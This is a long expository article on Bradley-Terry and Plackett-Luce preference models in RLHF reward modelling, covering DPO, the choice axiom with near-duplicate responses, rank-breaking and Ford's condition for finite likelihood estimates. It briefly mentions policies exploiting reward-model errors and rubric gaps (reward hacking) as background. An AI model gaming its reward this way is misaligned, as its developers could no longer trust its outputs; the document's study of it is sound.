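# Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce preference models and responses missing from the training comparisons

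## How comparisons between responses become a reward model

A language model responds to a prompt one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, sampling each token from a probability distribution. Training on a very large amount of text makes the responses fluent, but a fluent response can still be useless or false, and nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how good a response is. Developers therefore collect judgments about which responses to the same prompt are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use these judgments to fit a reward model, a second network that gives every response a number, and then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers.

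The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, long before language models, turns a record of wins and losses into scores for the contestants. The Plackett-Luce model does the same for rankings of three or more contestants. Statisticians have mostly applied both to closed lists, such as the players in a league or the wines at a tasting. In contrast, any finite string of tokens is a possible response to a prompt, and a dataset may contain only two of them.

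### One comparison

A developer samples two responses from the language model to the prompt "My bread came out dense. What went wrong?" Response A says the dough probably did not rise for long enough and explains how to check. Response B recommends doubling the yeast. A rater picks A. This adds one triple (x, y_w, y_l) to the dataset, where x is the prompt, y_w is the winning response (here A) and y_l is the losing response (here B). The triple does not record how much better A was, or whether either response was good.

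Raters find comparing responses easier than scoring them. Someone who could not say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say with confidence which of two is better, as Zhao points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory. But raters disagree. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained by RLHF, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second rater might well have picked the other response, so a model of the data has to be probabilistic.

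The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y), a real number, and that

P(A beats B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)].

Dividing top and bottom by exp r(x, A) gives the logistic form,

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised the model, but *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Where r is the reward, Zermelo worked directly with exp r and called it playing strength, so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four.

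If two raters each pick the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6% therefore implies a p of about 0.84, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that every pair in the dataset has the same reward difference.

Giving each contestant a single score is a strong assumption. Suppose that in a chess club Ann's score is 1 above Ben's and Ben's is 1 above Carla's. Ann's score is then 2 above Carla's, and the model predicts that Ann wins 88% of their games, even if the two have never played. A few comparisons can therefore rank a long list, but the model cannot represent a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, in which each option reliably beats the next. Fang and colleagues note that n contestants have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, which the model fits with n − 1 free numbers. For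 ten contestants, that is 45 probabilities and nine numbers. Zhao treats the formula as a local approximation to a messy feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss. That seems about right, since r does not represent raters' tiredness, their different ways of following instructions or their disagreements about values.

### Fitting the rewards

Nobody observes r, so it has to come from the triples. The standard method is maximum likelihood: choose the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable. If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add, so the log-likelihood is

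ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with one term for each triple. The reward-model loss is minus the average of these terms, and training makes it as small as possible. On the bread example, a model that gives A and B equal rewards has a loss of 0.69. If it puts A ahead by 1, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it puts B ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31.

As the winner's lead grows, the loss on a triple falls at a rate of 1 − σ(lead), which shows how strongly the triple influences training. The rate is 0.73 when the winner is behind by 1, 0.5 when the two are level and 0.05 when the winner is ahead by 3. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model orders wrongly or can barely separate. The rate never reaches zero, however large the lead, so for some datasets no finite scores maximize the likelihood.

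For chess players, r is a table with one entry per player, but for responses it is a network. In the standard design, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with a linear layer that outputs one number. Reward models of this kind range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used 6 billion, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

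The loss contains only differences between rewards for the same prompt, and this has a consequence that returns throughout the subject. Add any constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x. Then

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l),

and every probability stays where it was. Rewards of 1 and 0 for A and B fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 101 and 100. (Doubling the rewards is another matter. That would double the difference and move the probability from 0.73 to 0.88.) The zero point is therefore a convention. Statisticians often make the scores sum to zero, or set one contestant's score to zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that responses written by their contractors scored 0 on average.

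A reward of 5 therefore means nothing by itself. The comparisons provide no evidence that a response scoring 5 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 3 on another, and the winner of a pair may be the less bad of two bad responses.

### From rewards to a policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer turns back to the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol π. Training it simply to maximize reward would be risky, because the reward model is itself only an estimate, and a policy that searches hard enough for high scores will find its errors. RLHF therefore keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy, π_ref, usually the model from which this stage of training starts. The objective is to maximize

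E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy moves towards responses that are rare under the reference. The positive number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

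This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves −β KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π_r, so π_r maximizes the objective.

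The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Suppose the bread prompt had only three possible responses: A, B and a response C, which asks how long the dough rose and how warm the kitchen was. Let their reference probabilities be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and their rewards 1, 0 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.23, B 0.26 and C 0.51. Lowering β to 0.25 gives the reward much more influence, and A rises to 0.86. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, though Zhao notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

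Adding the arbitrary constant c(x) to every reward does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies each numerator and Z(x) by the same factor. The algorithms developers use in practice can share this property. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes as a standard component of post-training, samples several responses to each prompt. It makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below, so a constant added to every reward in the group cancels.

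Nobody can compute π_r directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of length 100 alone. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning, which samples responses, scores them and gradually adjusts the policy towards the optimum, π_r.

### Leaving out the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sum. The equation that expresses the reward through the optimal policy contains the troublesome Z(x), but Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. Subtract the equation for the loser from the equation for the winner and the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

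r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[π_r(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_r(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The normalizer contributes the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt, so it cancels in this difference, like the constant shifts discussed earlier. It cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt.

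Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π_r and fits it to the triples by maximum likelihood. The loss on one triple is

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), where r̂(x, y) = β log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The quantity r̂, called the implicit reward, is positive for responses that training has made more likely than they were under the reference and negative for those it has made less likely. In the three-response example with β = 1, the optimal policy moved A from 0.1 to 0.232 and B from 0.3 to 0.256, so their implicit rewards are 0.84 and −0.16. The difference is 1, as the algebra requires, and each implicit reward is lower than the original reward by log Z(x), which is 0.16.

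So DPO still fits a Bradley-Terry model, with the same loss and the same triples, and only the form of the reward function differs. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality under mild assumptions, because for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the largest changes where the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. The developer needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. However, the equivalence with RLHF applies to exact optima over all possible policies, and a finite set of triples does not by itself guarantee that either procedure reaches them.

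### Current use

Bradley-Terry reward models are now one of several sources of reward for training policies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* uses them as the main reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the response. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its RLHF rewards from a public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, but warns that Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded and noisy. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers keep the RLHF objective but replace the reward model with a test of correctness, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Developers also replace it with a language model that acts as judge, which *IRPM* (2026) reports is increasingly common. Beam's developers use such a judge, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that its pairwise verdicts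 worked better than separate scores, which fell within about a quarter of the reward range for each group of responses. Other developers give the judge a rubric, or list of explicit criteria, though *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that policies learn to exploit gaps in the rubric. DPO also remains in use, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tests its rubric-based rewards by training policies with both DPO and GRPO.

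### The response that nobody compared

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with a public arena that ranks whole language models using the same Bradley-Terry formula. The arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model was in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response is compared only once, with one other response, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. The arena also only has to score the models on its list, whereas a reward model has to score new responses from the policy.

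In the bread example, the rater compared only A with B. We made up C's reward of 0 so that we could do the arithmetic. If we set it to 2 instead, the probability that A beats B is still 0.73 and the log-likelihood is unchanged, so the dataset gives no reason to prefer either value. But at β = 1, the change raises the probability that the optimal policy answers with C from 51% to 89%.

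## Ranking several responses with the Plackett-Luce model

A developer who wants response C in the data can show the rater all three answers to the bread prompt and ask for a ranking from best to worst. The Bradley-Terry model covers only pairs, but the Plackett-Luce model, which combines work by the psychologist Duncan Luce (1959) and the statistician Robin Plackett (1975), extends it to rankings of any length. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on until only one is left.

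At each step, the rater picks a response with its softmax probability, which is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the responses still in the set. Suppose A, B and C now have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the rater picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. With A gone, the rater picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.731, which leaves C last. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486. The reverse ranking has probability 0.024.

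For K responses, numbered from best to worst, the formula is

P(y_1, …, y_K) = ∏ exp r(x, y_k) / [exp r(x, y_k) + … + exp r(x, y_K)],

where the product runs from k = 1 to K − 1. With K = 2 there is one factor left, and it is the Bradley-Terry probability. A constant added to every reward cancels here too.

The two models also agree on pairs within a longer ranking. A is above B in three of the six possible rankings of A, B and C. The probabilities of these three rankings are 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, which add up to 0.731, the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for a reward difference of 1. More generally, the probability of a given order among some responses is the same whichever other responses the rater ranked with them. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, call this property internal consistency.

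Fang and colleagues describe another way to arrive at the same probabilities. Suppose the rater's impression of each response is its reward plus random noise, drawn independently for each response from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). If the rater sorts the responses by impression, the resulting rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

### Training a policy on rankings

DPO carries over to rankings with one substitution. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy's implicit reward, r̂, in the place of r. The normalizer Z(x) cancels from each factor, as it did for pairs. The loss on one ranking is

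−Σ log { exp r̂(x, y_k) / [exp r̂(x, y_k) + … + exp r̂(x, y_K)] },

again with k running from 1 to K − 1. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference policy. All implicit rewards are then zero, the six rankings of three responses are equally probable, and the loss is log 6, or 1.79. A policy whose implicit rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 has a loss of 0.72 on the ranking A, B, C.

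Some developers keep only the first term of this sum. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training language models to follow complex instructions, compares one preferred response with n others, without ranking those n among themselves.

### The choice axiom and near-duplicates

With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the odds of picking A over B are 2.72 to 1, whether the rater sees only those two responses (probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269) or C as well (0.665 and 0.245). Luce made this a general principle, now called Luce's choice axiom: the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Han and Xu show that the axiom and the successive-choice procedure together define the Plackett-Luce model.

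Real raters can easily violate it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the advice in response A, which says the dough needed longer to rise, and 40% prefer the advice in B, which says to double the yeast. The odds are then 3 to 2 for A over B. Now add A′, which gives A's advice in slightly different words. The raters who prefer that advice split evenly between the two versions, so A gets 30% of first choices, A′ gets 30% and B gets 40%. The odds of A over B are now 3 to 4, although no rater has changed their mind about which advice is better.

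Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) calculate the rewards for a case with these numbers in *RLHF and IIA*. A model fitted to the first choices matches the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so it gives B a higher reward than A, by log(4/3), or 0.29. A model fitted only to comparisons between A and B gives A the higher reward, by log(3/2), or 0.41. These are the results with unlimited data, so collecting more would not remove the disagreement.

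They also tested this on a reward model built from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and the responses were short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, with instructions that led it to pick a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time. When each training example had one response from each model, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. When each example had one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. As in the bread case, the three similar responses split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, so each ranks below the single GPT-3.5 response, which gets 30%.

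In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, 60% of raters preferred one kind of message, and the reference policy already produced that kind 80% of the time. When trained on pairs, both RLHF and DPO learned to produce the popular kind. When trained on larger sets, both learned to produce the other kind, because the popular messages were mostly competing with each other. We can't estimate how often this happens in practice from one prompt and simulated raters. But the conditions for it are common, since a developer who samples several responses from one policy will often get several versions of the same answer.

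### Full rankings, first choices and pairs

A developer with a full ranking can use only the first choice, which keeps one factor of the formula and ignores the order of the rest. Another option is rank-breaking, which splits the ranking into all the pairs it implies and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the example of a ranking of four items, which yields six pairs. A ranking of K items yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each of InstructGPT's rankings became between 6 and 36 pairs.

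Pairs taken from the same ranking are dependent. If A beats B and B beats C in a ranking, A must beat C, so the third pair adds no information. The dependence comes from noise in the rater's impressions, because an unusually good impression of A helps it against both B and C. The Bradley-Terry likelihood multiplies the three pair probabilities as if three raters had each judged one pair. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it gives 13% of the probability to cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, or the reverse), which no ranking can contain. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains simulated robots on rankings, describes rank-breaking (splitting a ranking into pairs) as keeping the data but losing the joint structure.

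The loss from fitting pairs instead of whole rankings is small if the rankings are complete. Because of internal consistency, each pair taken alone has the correct Bradley-Terry probability, so the fitted rewards still approach the true ones as data accumulate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. They also prove that fitting the whole ranking gives estimates with a smaller variance in large samples. In Han and Xu's simulations, the standard deviation was only slightly larger with pairs.

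The dependence matters more for judging how precise the estimates are. Counting 36 pairs from one ranking as 36 independent comparisons makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Han and Xu derive a formula for the standard deviation that corrects for pairs with a response in common. The corresponding formula for full rankings goes through every possible order, which for eight responses takes 720 times as much computation. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) avoids the dependence by using only pairs with no response in common, which are independent under the Plackett-Luce model. However, a ranking of four responses then yields two pairs instead of six.

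Splitting rankings into pairs, called rank-breaking, is riskier when the rankings are incomplete. Suppose the rater marks only the worst of the three responses. If that is C, the implied pairs are A over C and B over C. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the rater marks A as worst with probability 0.053, B with 0.245 and C with 0.702. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the implied pairs then puts A ahead of B by log(0.245/0.053), or about 1.52, when the true difference is 1. Adding raters does not remove the error, because a pair enters the data only when one of its members came last. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns of this error when developers give equal weight to every pair from a partial ranking, and the favourable result for simple rank-breaking in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) likewise covers only complete rankings. If the rater instead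 marks only the best response, pairing it with each of the others gives the correct odds, provided the choice axiom holds.

The near-duplicate case shows how much the choice of data can matter when the axiom fails. Suppose the 60% who like A's advice rank A and A′ above B, in either order, and the other 40% rank B above both. With unlimited data, the fitted rewards are as follows.

| What the developer fits | A's reward minus B's |
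|---|---|
| First choice from A, A′ and B | −0.29 |
| All pairs cut from the full rankings | 0.41 |
| Full rankings | 0.69 |

The result for full rankings comes from maximizing 0.4 log a − log(2 + a) − 0.6 log(1 + a), where a is exp r(B) divided by exp r(A). The maximum is at a = 1/2, which implies a split of about 67:33 between A and B. Full rankings therefore get the order right here but exaggerate the gap, while pairs recover the 60:40 split exactly. Although full rankings are the most efficient method when the model is true, pairs are more accurate in this example, where it is false. This is a decent argument for pairs if a set is likely to contain several versions of one answer.

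### Ranking the comparisons themselves

A ranking leaves out how far apart the responses are. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra, 2026) gives the example of a user who scores three items 0, 5 and 4. Once the scores are converted to comparisons, the item scored 5 beats the item scored 4 just as it beats the item scored 0. The share of wins would show the distance if many raters judged each pair, but most preference datasets have too few judgments per pair.

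*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the Plackett-Luce model to recover some of this information. The method ranks comparisons instead of responses, from the strongest preference to the weakest. The score of a comparison is the winner's lead, r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). Every ranking ends with an artificial item whose score is fixed at 0, which makes the ranking improbable if any lead is negative. When a ranking contains only one comparison, its probability is exp(lead) / [exp(lead) + 1], which is the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking can mix comparisons from different prompts because the arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels within each lead.

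The method needs some sign of how strong a preference was. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgments of each comparison:

- Agreement among the raters worked best. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and it matched that loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
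- The raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.
- Response time, on the theory that people decide faster when the difference is large, did poorly. The raters also had to fill in categories and justifications, which may have swamped the signal.

Measuring agreement requires several raters per comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues did not use these reward models to train a language model, so the effect on text policies is unknown. MultiPref has 10,461 distinct responses to 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt. ResponseRank can improve the spacing of the rewards for these responses, but it does not add new responses to the data.

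### Every list is finite

A has a probability of 0.665 of ranking first among A, B and C. Calculating the probability that a rater would prefer A to every other possible response to the prompt would require a denominator that sums exp r(x, y) over all strings of tokens. Neither the Bradley-Terry nor the Plackett-Luce model computes that sum.

If the choice axiom holds, the odds of choosing A over B are the same in a set of three as in any larger set, so developers can estimate them from a short list of responses. But the likelihood then doesn't include the rewards of responses outside the list, just as it didn't include C's reward when the rater compared only A with B.

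Longer lists bring more responses into the data, but a list of nine covers hardly more of the possible responses than a list of two. Being ranked also doesn't guarantee that a response gets a finite reward. If A, B, C is the only ranking in the data, its probability keeps rising towards 1 as the gaps between the three rewards grow.

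## When a maximum-likelihood estimate exists and is unique

The likelihood of a single ranking of A, B and C has no maximum at finite rewards, but the likelihood of some other sets of comparisons does. In 1957 Lester Ford published the condition that distinguishes the two cases. It assumes that each response has its own reward, which can change without affecting the others, like a player's rating in a chess rating list. A reward model calculates all its rewards from the same network weights, so they aren't independent in this way, but the independent case shows how much the comparisons alone determine.

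### Four responses and five comparisons

Suppose that raters make three comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which can easily happen when raters disagree. The likelihood is

σ(r_A − r_B) × σ(r_B − r_C) × σ(r_C − r_A).

The three gaps, each the winner's reward minus the loser's, add up to zero, so increasing one decreases at least one of the others. The likelihood is highest when all three rewards are equal, where it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125. Raising A's reward to 1 while B and C stay at 0 lowers it to 0.098. The estimate is finite, and it is unique up to adding the same constant to all three rewards.

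If we add a response D that no rater has compared with anything, a maximum exists but is not unique. D's reward does not appear in the likelihood, so the likelihood is 0.125 whether that reward is 0, 5 or −100.

Next, a rater compares A with D and picks A, which multiplies the likelihood by σ(r_A − r_D). With A, B and C at 0, the likelihood is 0.063 if D's reward is 0, 0.119 if it is −3 and 0.12499 if it is −10. The likelihood approaches 0.125 as D's reward decreases but never reaches it, so no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists.

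Finally, D beats B. Lowering D's reward now makes this win less probable, which stops the fall. At the maximum, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. C and D have each won one of two comparisons, and both faced A and B, so they get the same reward. Call it 0. Their expected wins add up to one only if A and B are equally far from 0 on opposite sides, at t and −t. A has won two of its three comparisons, so

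σ(2t) + 2σ(t) = 2,

which gives t ≈ 0.53. The rewards are therefore 0.53 for A, −0.53 for B and 0 for C and D. It may seem odd that C, which beat the strongest response, does no better than D, which beat the weakest. But C also lost to the weakest, and the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on how many comparisons a response won and whom it faced.

### Ford's condition

Ford proved that a unique finite estimate exists if and only if, however you split the responses into two non-empty groups, some response in each group has beaten a response in the other. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, restates this in terms of the comparison graph, which has a node for each response and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The condition holds exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that you can get from every response to every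 other by following arrows.

The two versions are equivalent. If no chain of wins leads from response i to response j, the responses can be split into one group containing i and every response a chain from i can reach, and another containing the rest, including j. No response in i's group has beaten one in the other group, because a chain from i would then reach that response too, so Ford's condition fails. Conversely, if one group has no win over the other, no chain leads from the first group to the second.

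In the example, the arrows run from A to B to C and back to A. D joins this cycle only if it has both an arrow in (from A) and an arrow out (to B). Every response needs at least one win and one loss, so n responses need at least n comparisons. Preference datasets that compare each response only once can't satisfy the condition for a unique estimate to exist.

A maximum-likelihood estimate can fail to exist even when every team has at least one win and one loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives an example with four teams in two pairs. The teams in each pair play each other twice and win one game each. In the only other game, a team from one pair plays a team from the other. The losing team's pair has no win over the other pair, so the estimated gap between the pairs is infinite.

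### Why the condition is necessary

Suppose Ford's condition fails, so some group S has no win over the remaining group T. Adding 1 to the reward of every response in T leaves the gaps inside each group the same, so only the probabilities of comparisons between the groups can change.

If raters never compared S with T, adding 1 to T's rewards leaves the likelihood unchanged. Any maximum is then one of infinitely many, which differ in how high T's rewards are relative to S's. If raters did compare them, T won every time, and adding 1 to T's rewards makes each of those wins more probable. This raises the likelihood for any finite rewards, so there is no finite maximum.

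### Why the condition is sufficient

The other direction has two parts. We need to show that a finite maximum exists and that there is only one.

To prove existence, Hunter takes some of the rewards to infinity and shows that the likelihood falls to zero (he credits part of the idea to Ford). An explicit bound can replace this limit argument. If all rewards are equal, every outcome has probability 1/2, so the likelihood of N comparisons is 2^(−N). Any rewards that do at least as well must give each outcome a probability of at least 2^(−N), because the other factors cannot exceed 1. By the logistic formula, a loser's reward can then exceed its winner's by at most log(2^N − 1).

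Under Ford's condition, a chain of at most n − 1 wins leads from any response i to any other response j. The reward can rise by at most log(2^N − 1) at each step, so j's reward is at most (n − 1) log(2^N − 1) above i's. Another chain leads from j to i, so i's reward can exceed j's by at most the same amount. Only rewards within these limits can maximize the likelihood, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set.

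With all five comparisons in the example, the limit is 3 × log 31, or about 10.3. The largest actual gap is 1.06, but any finite limit is enough for the proof. Without D's win over B, no chain leads from D back to A, and nothing limits how far A's reward can rise above D's.

The maximum-likelihood rewards are unique up to a common constant. Suppose two sets of rewards both reach the maximum. Because log σ is strictly concave, its value at the midpoint of two different gaps is higher than the average of its values at those gaps. If the two sets gave different gaps in any comparison, the average of the two sets would therefore have a higher likelihood than the maximum, which is impossible. The gaps must then be the same in every comparison, so the rewards of the two responses being compared differ between the sets by the same amount. Since chains of comparisons link all the responses, that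 amount is the same for every response.

The uniqueness argument requires only that the graph be connected when the direction of the arrows is ignored. The likelihood therefore has at most one maximum for such a graph, and exactly one if the graph is strongly connected.

Zermelo's 1929 algorithm makes the two kinds of failure visible in the arithmetic. It repeatedly replaces each response's strength, exp r, with

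(number of wins) / (sum over its comparisons of 1 / [own strength + opponent's strength]).

Hunter shows that under Ford's condition this iteration converges to the unique estimate from any starting point. In the example with five comparisons and equal starting strengths of 1, the first round gives 1.33 for A, 0.67 for B, and 1 for C and D. If D's only comparison is its loss to A, the formula gives D a strength of 0 in the first round, which corresponds to a reward of minus infinity. If no rater has compared D with anything, the formula gives 0/0 for its strength.

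### What the comparisons determine for each pair

Ford's condition is a verdict on the whole graph, but a failure need not affect every pair. Butler and Whelan sort the pairs by the chains of wins between them:

- If chains lead both ways between i and j, the fitted probability that i beats j is strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a chain leads from i to j but none leads back, the fitted probability that i beats j is 1.
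- If no chain leads either way, the probability is arbitrary, and any value from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

After A's win over D, but before D's win over B, the fitted probabilities among A, B and C are all 0.5. One rater's choice of A over D makes the fitted probability of beating D equal to 1 for all three. This includes B, which no rater has yet compared with D, because a chain of wins leads from B to C to A to D.

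The predicted probability that one response beats another can be arbitrary even when both appear in the training comparisons. Suppose that A also beats a fifth response, E, which has no other comparisons. The scores of D and E now both go to minus infinity, but no chain of wins leads from either response to the other. The likelihood approaches the same upper limit whether D's score stays 10 above E's or 10 below it. The comparisons therefore provide no basis for ranking D against E, even though the comparison graph is connected.

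Butler and Whelan turn the classification into a procedure. A standard algorithm finds all the chains in time proportional to n³. The analyst then removes the comparisons with a fitted probability of 1 and estimates the remaining probabilities, which requires only finite gaps. The procedure is worth running before fitting anything because, according to Butler and Whelan, when an iterative method reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some of the estimates do not exist.

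They also propose a finite score for ranking teams when some rewards are infinite. It is the share of games a team would be expected to win if it played every other team equally often, with arbitrary probabilities set to 0.5. After D's loss to A, D scores 0 and A, B and C each score 0.67. Before D has been compared with any of them, all four score 0.5. D's 0.5 is then purely a convention, but it equals A's score, which is based on one win and one loss.

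### The same problem in logistic regression

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by applying the logistic function to a weighted sum of inputs. The weights are the rewards, and for each comparison the winner's input is 1, the loser's is −1 and every other response's is 0. Butler and Whelan apply results from Albert and Anderson (1984) and Santner and Duffy (1986) on when such regressions lack finite estimates. These results distinguish three situations.

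Complete separation means that some set of rewards puts every winner above its loser. As those rewards are scaled up, the probability of every observed outcome approaches 1, and so does the likelihood. Complete separation occurs exactly when the comparison graph contains no cycles. In quasi-complete separation, no set of rewards puts every winner above its loser, but some set puts at least one winner above its loser and no winner below. The likelihood then has an upper limit below 1 that no finite rewards reach. Overlap means that any set of rewards that puts the winner above the loser in one comparison puts the winner below the loser in another, so scaling the rewards up makes some outcome less probable.

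The stages of the example, together with the case in which A's win over B is the only comparison, fall into place as follows.

| Comparisons | Fitted P(A beats B) | Fitted P(A beats D) | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beat B | 1 | arbitrary | complete separation |
| A beat B, B beat C, C beat A | 0.5 | arbitrary | overlap among A, B and C; nothing on D |
| The same, and A beat D | 0.5 | 1 | quasi-complete separation |
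| The same, and D beat B | 0.74 | 0.63 | overlap |

A test for separation does not detect the problem with an unseen response. In the second row, scoring any winner above its loser means scoring another winner below its loser, so the data are not separated. But D's input is 0 in every comparison, so its weight could be anything.

### One phrase for two failures

Statisticians often say "the MLE does not exist" both when there is no finite maximum and when the maximum is not unique. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) defines the phrase as the lack of a finite maximum, but also applies it to any disconnected comparison graph, even though the likelihood for such a graph can have a maximum. In the cycle with D left out, the likelihood can reach its maximum of 0.125 with any reward for D.

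The distinction matters because the two failures need different cures. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, deals with cases like the 2008 season of the National Football League, in which the Detroit Lions won no games. Yan adds a small fraction of a win in each direction for every pair of teams that met. He proves that this gives a unique finite estimate if and only if the graph is in one piece. It would rescue D after its loss to A, but an unseen D has met nobody and would gain nothing. D then needs either a comparison or an assumption from outside the data. (A penalty on large rewards would also give it a value, but that value would come entirely from the penalty.)

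The bread prompt has both problems, since A's lead over B has no finite estimate and C's reward is arbitrary. A penalty on the gap between A and B would still not determine whether C is better than either.

Even a well-organized league can fail to meet the condition. Fujii (2023) warns in *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* that data collected without statistical control may also fail to meet it.

### Rankings

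Ford's condition applies almost unchanged to the Plackett-Luce model. Hunter counts i as beating j whenever a ranking places i above j. A unique finite estimate then exists if and only if, for every split of the items into two nonempty groups, each group contains an item that beats an item in the other group at least once.

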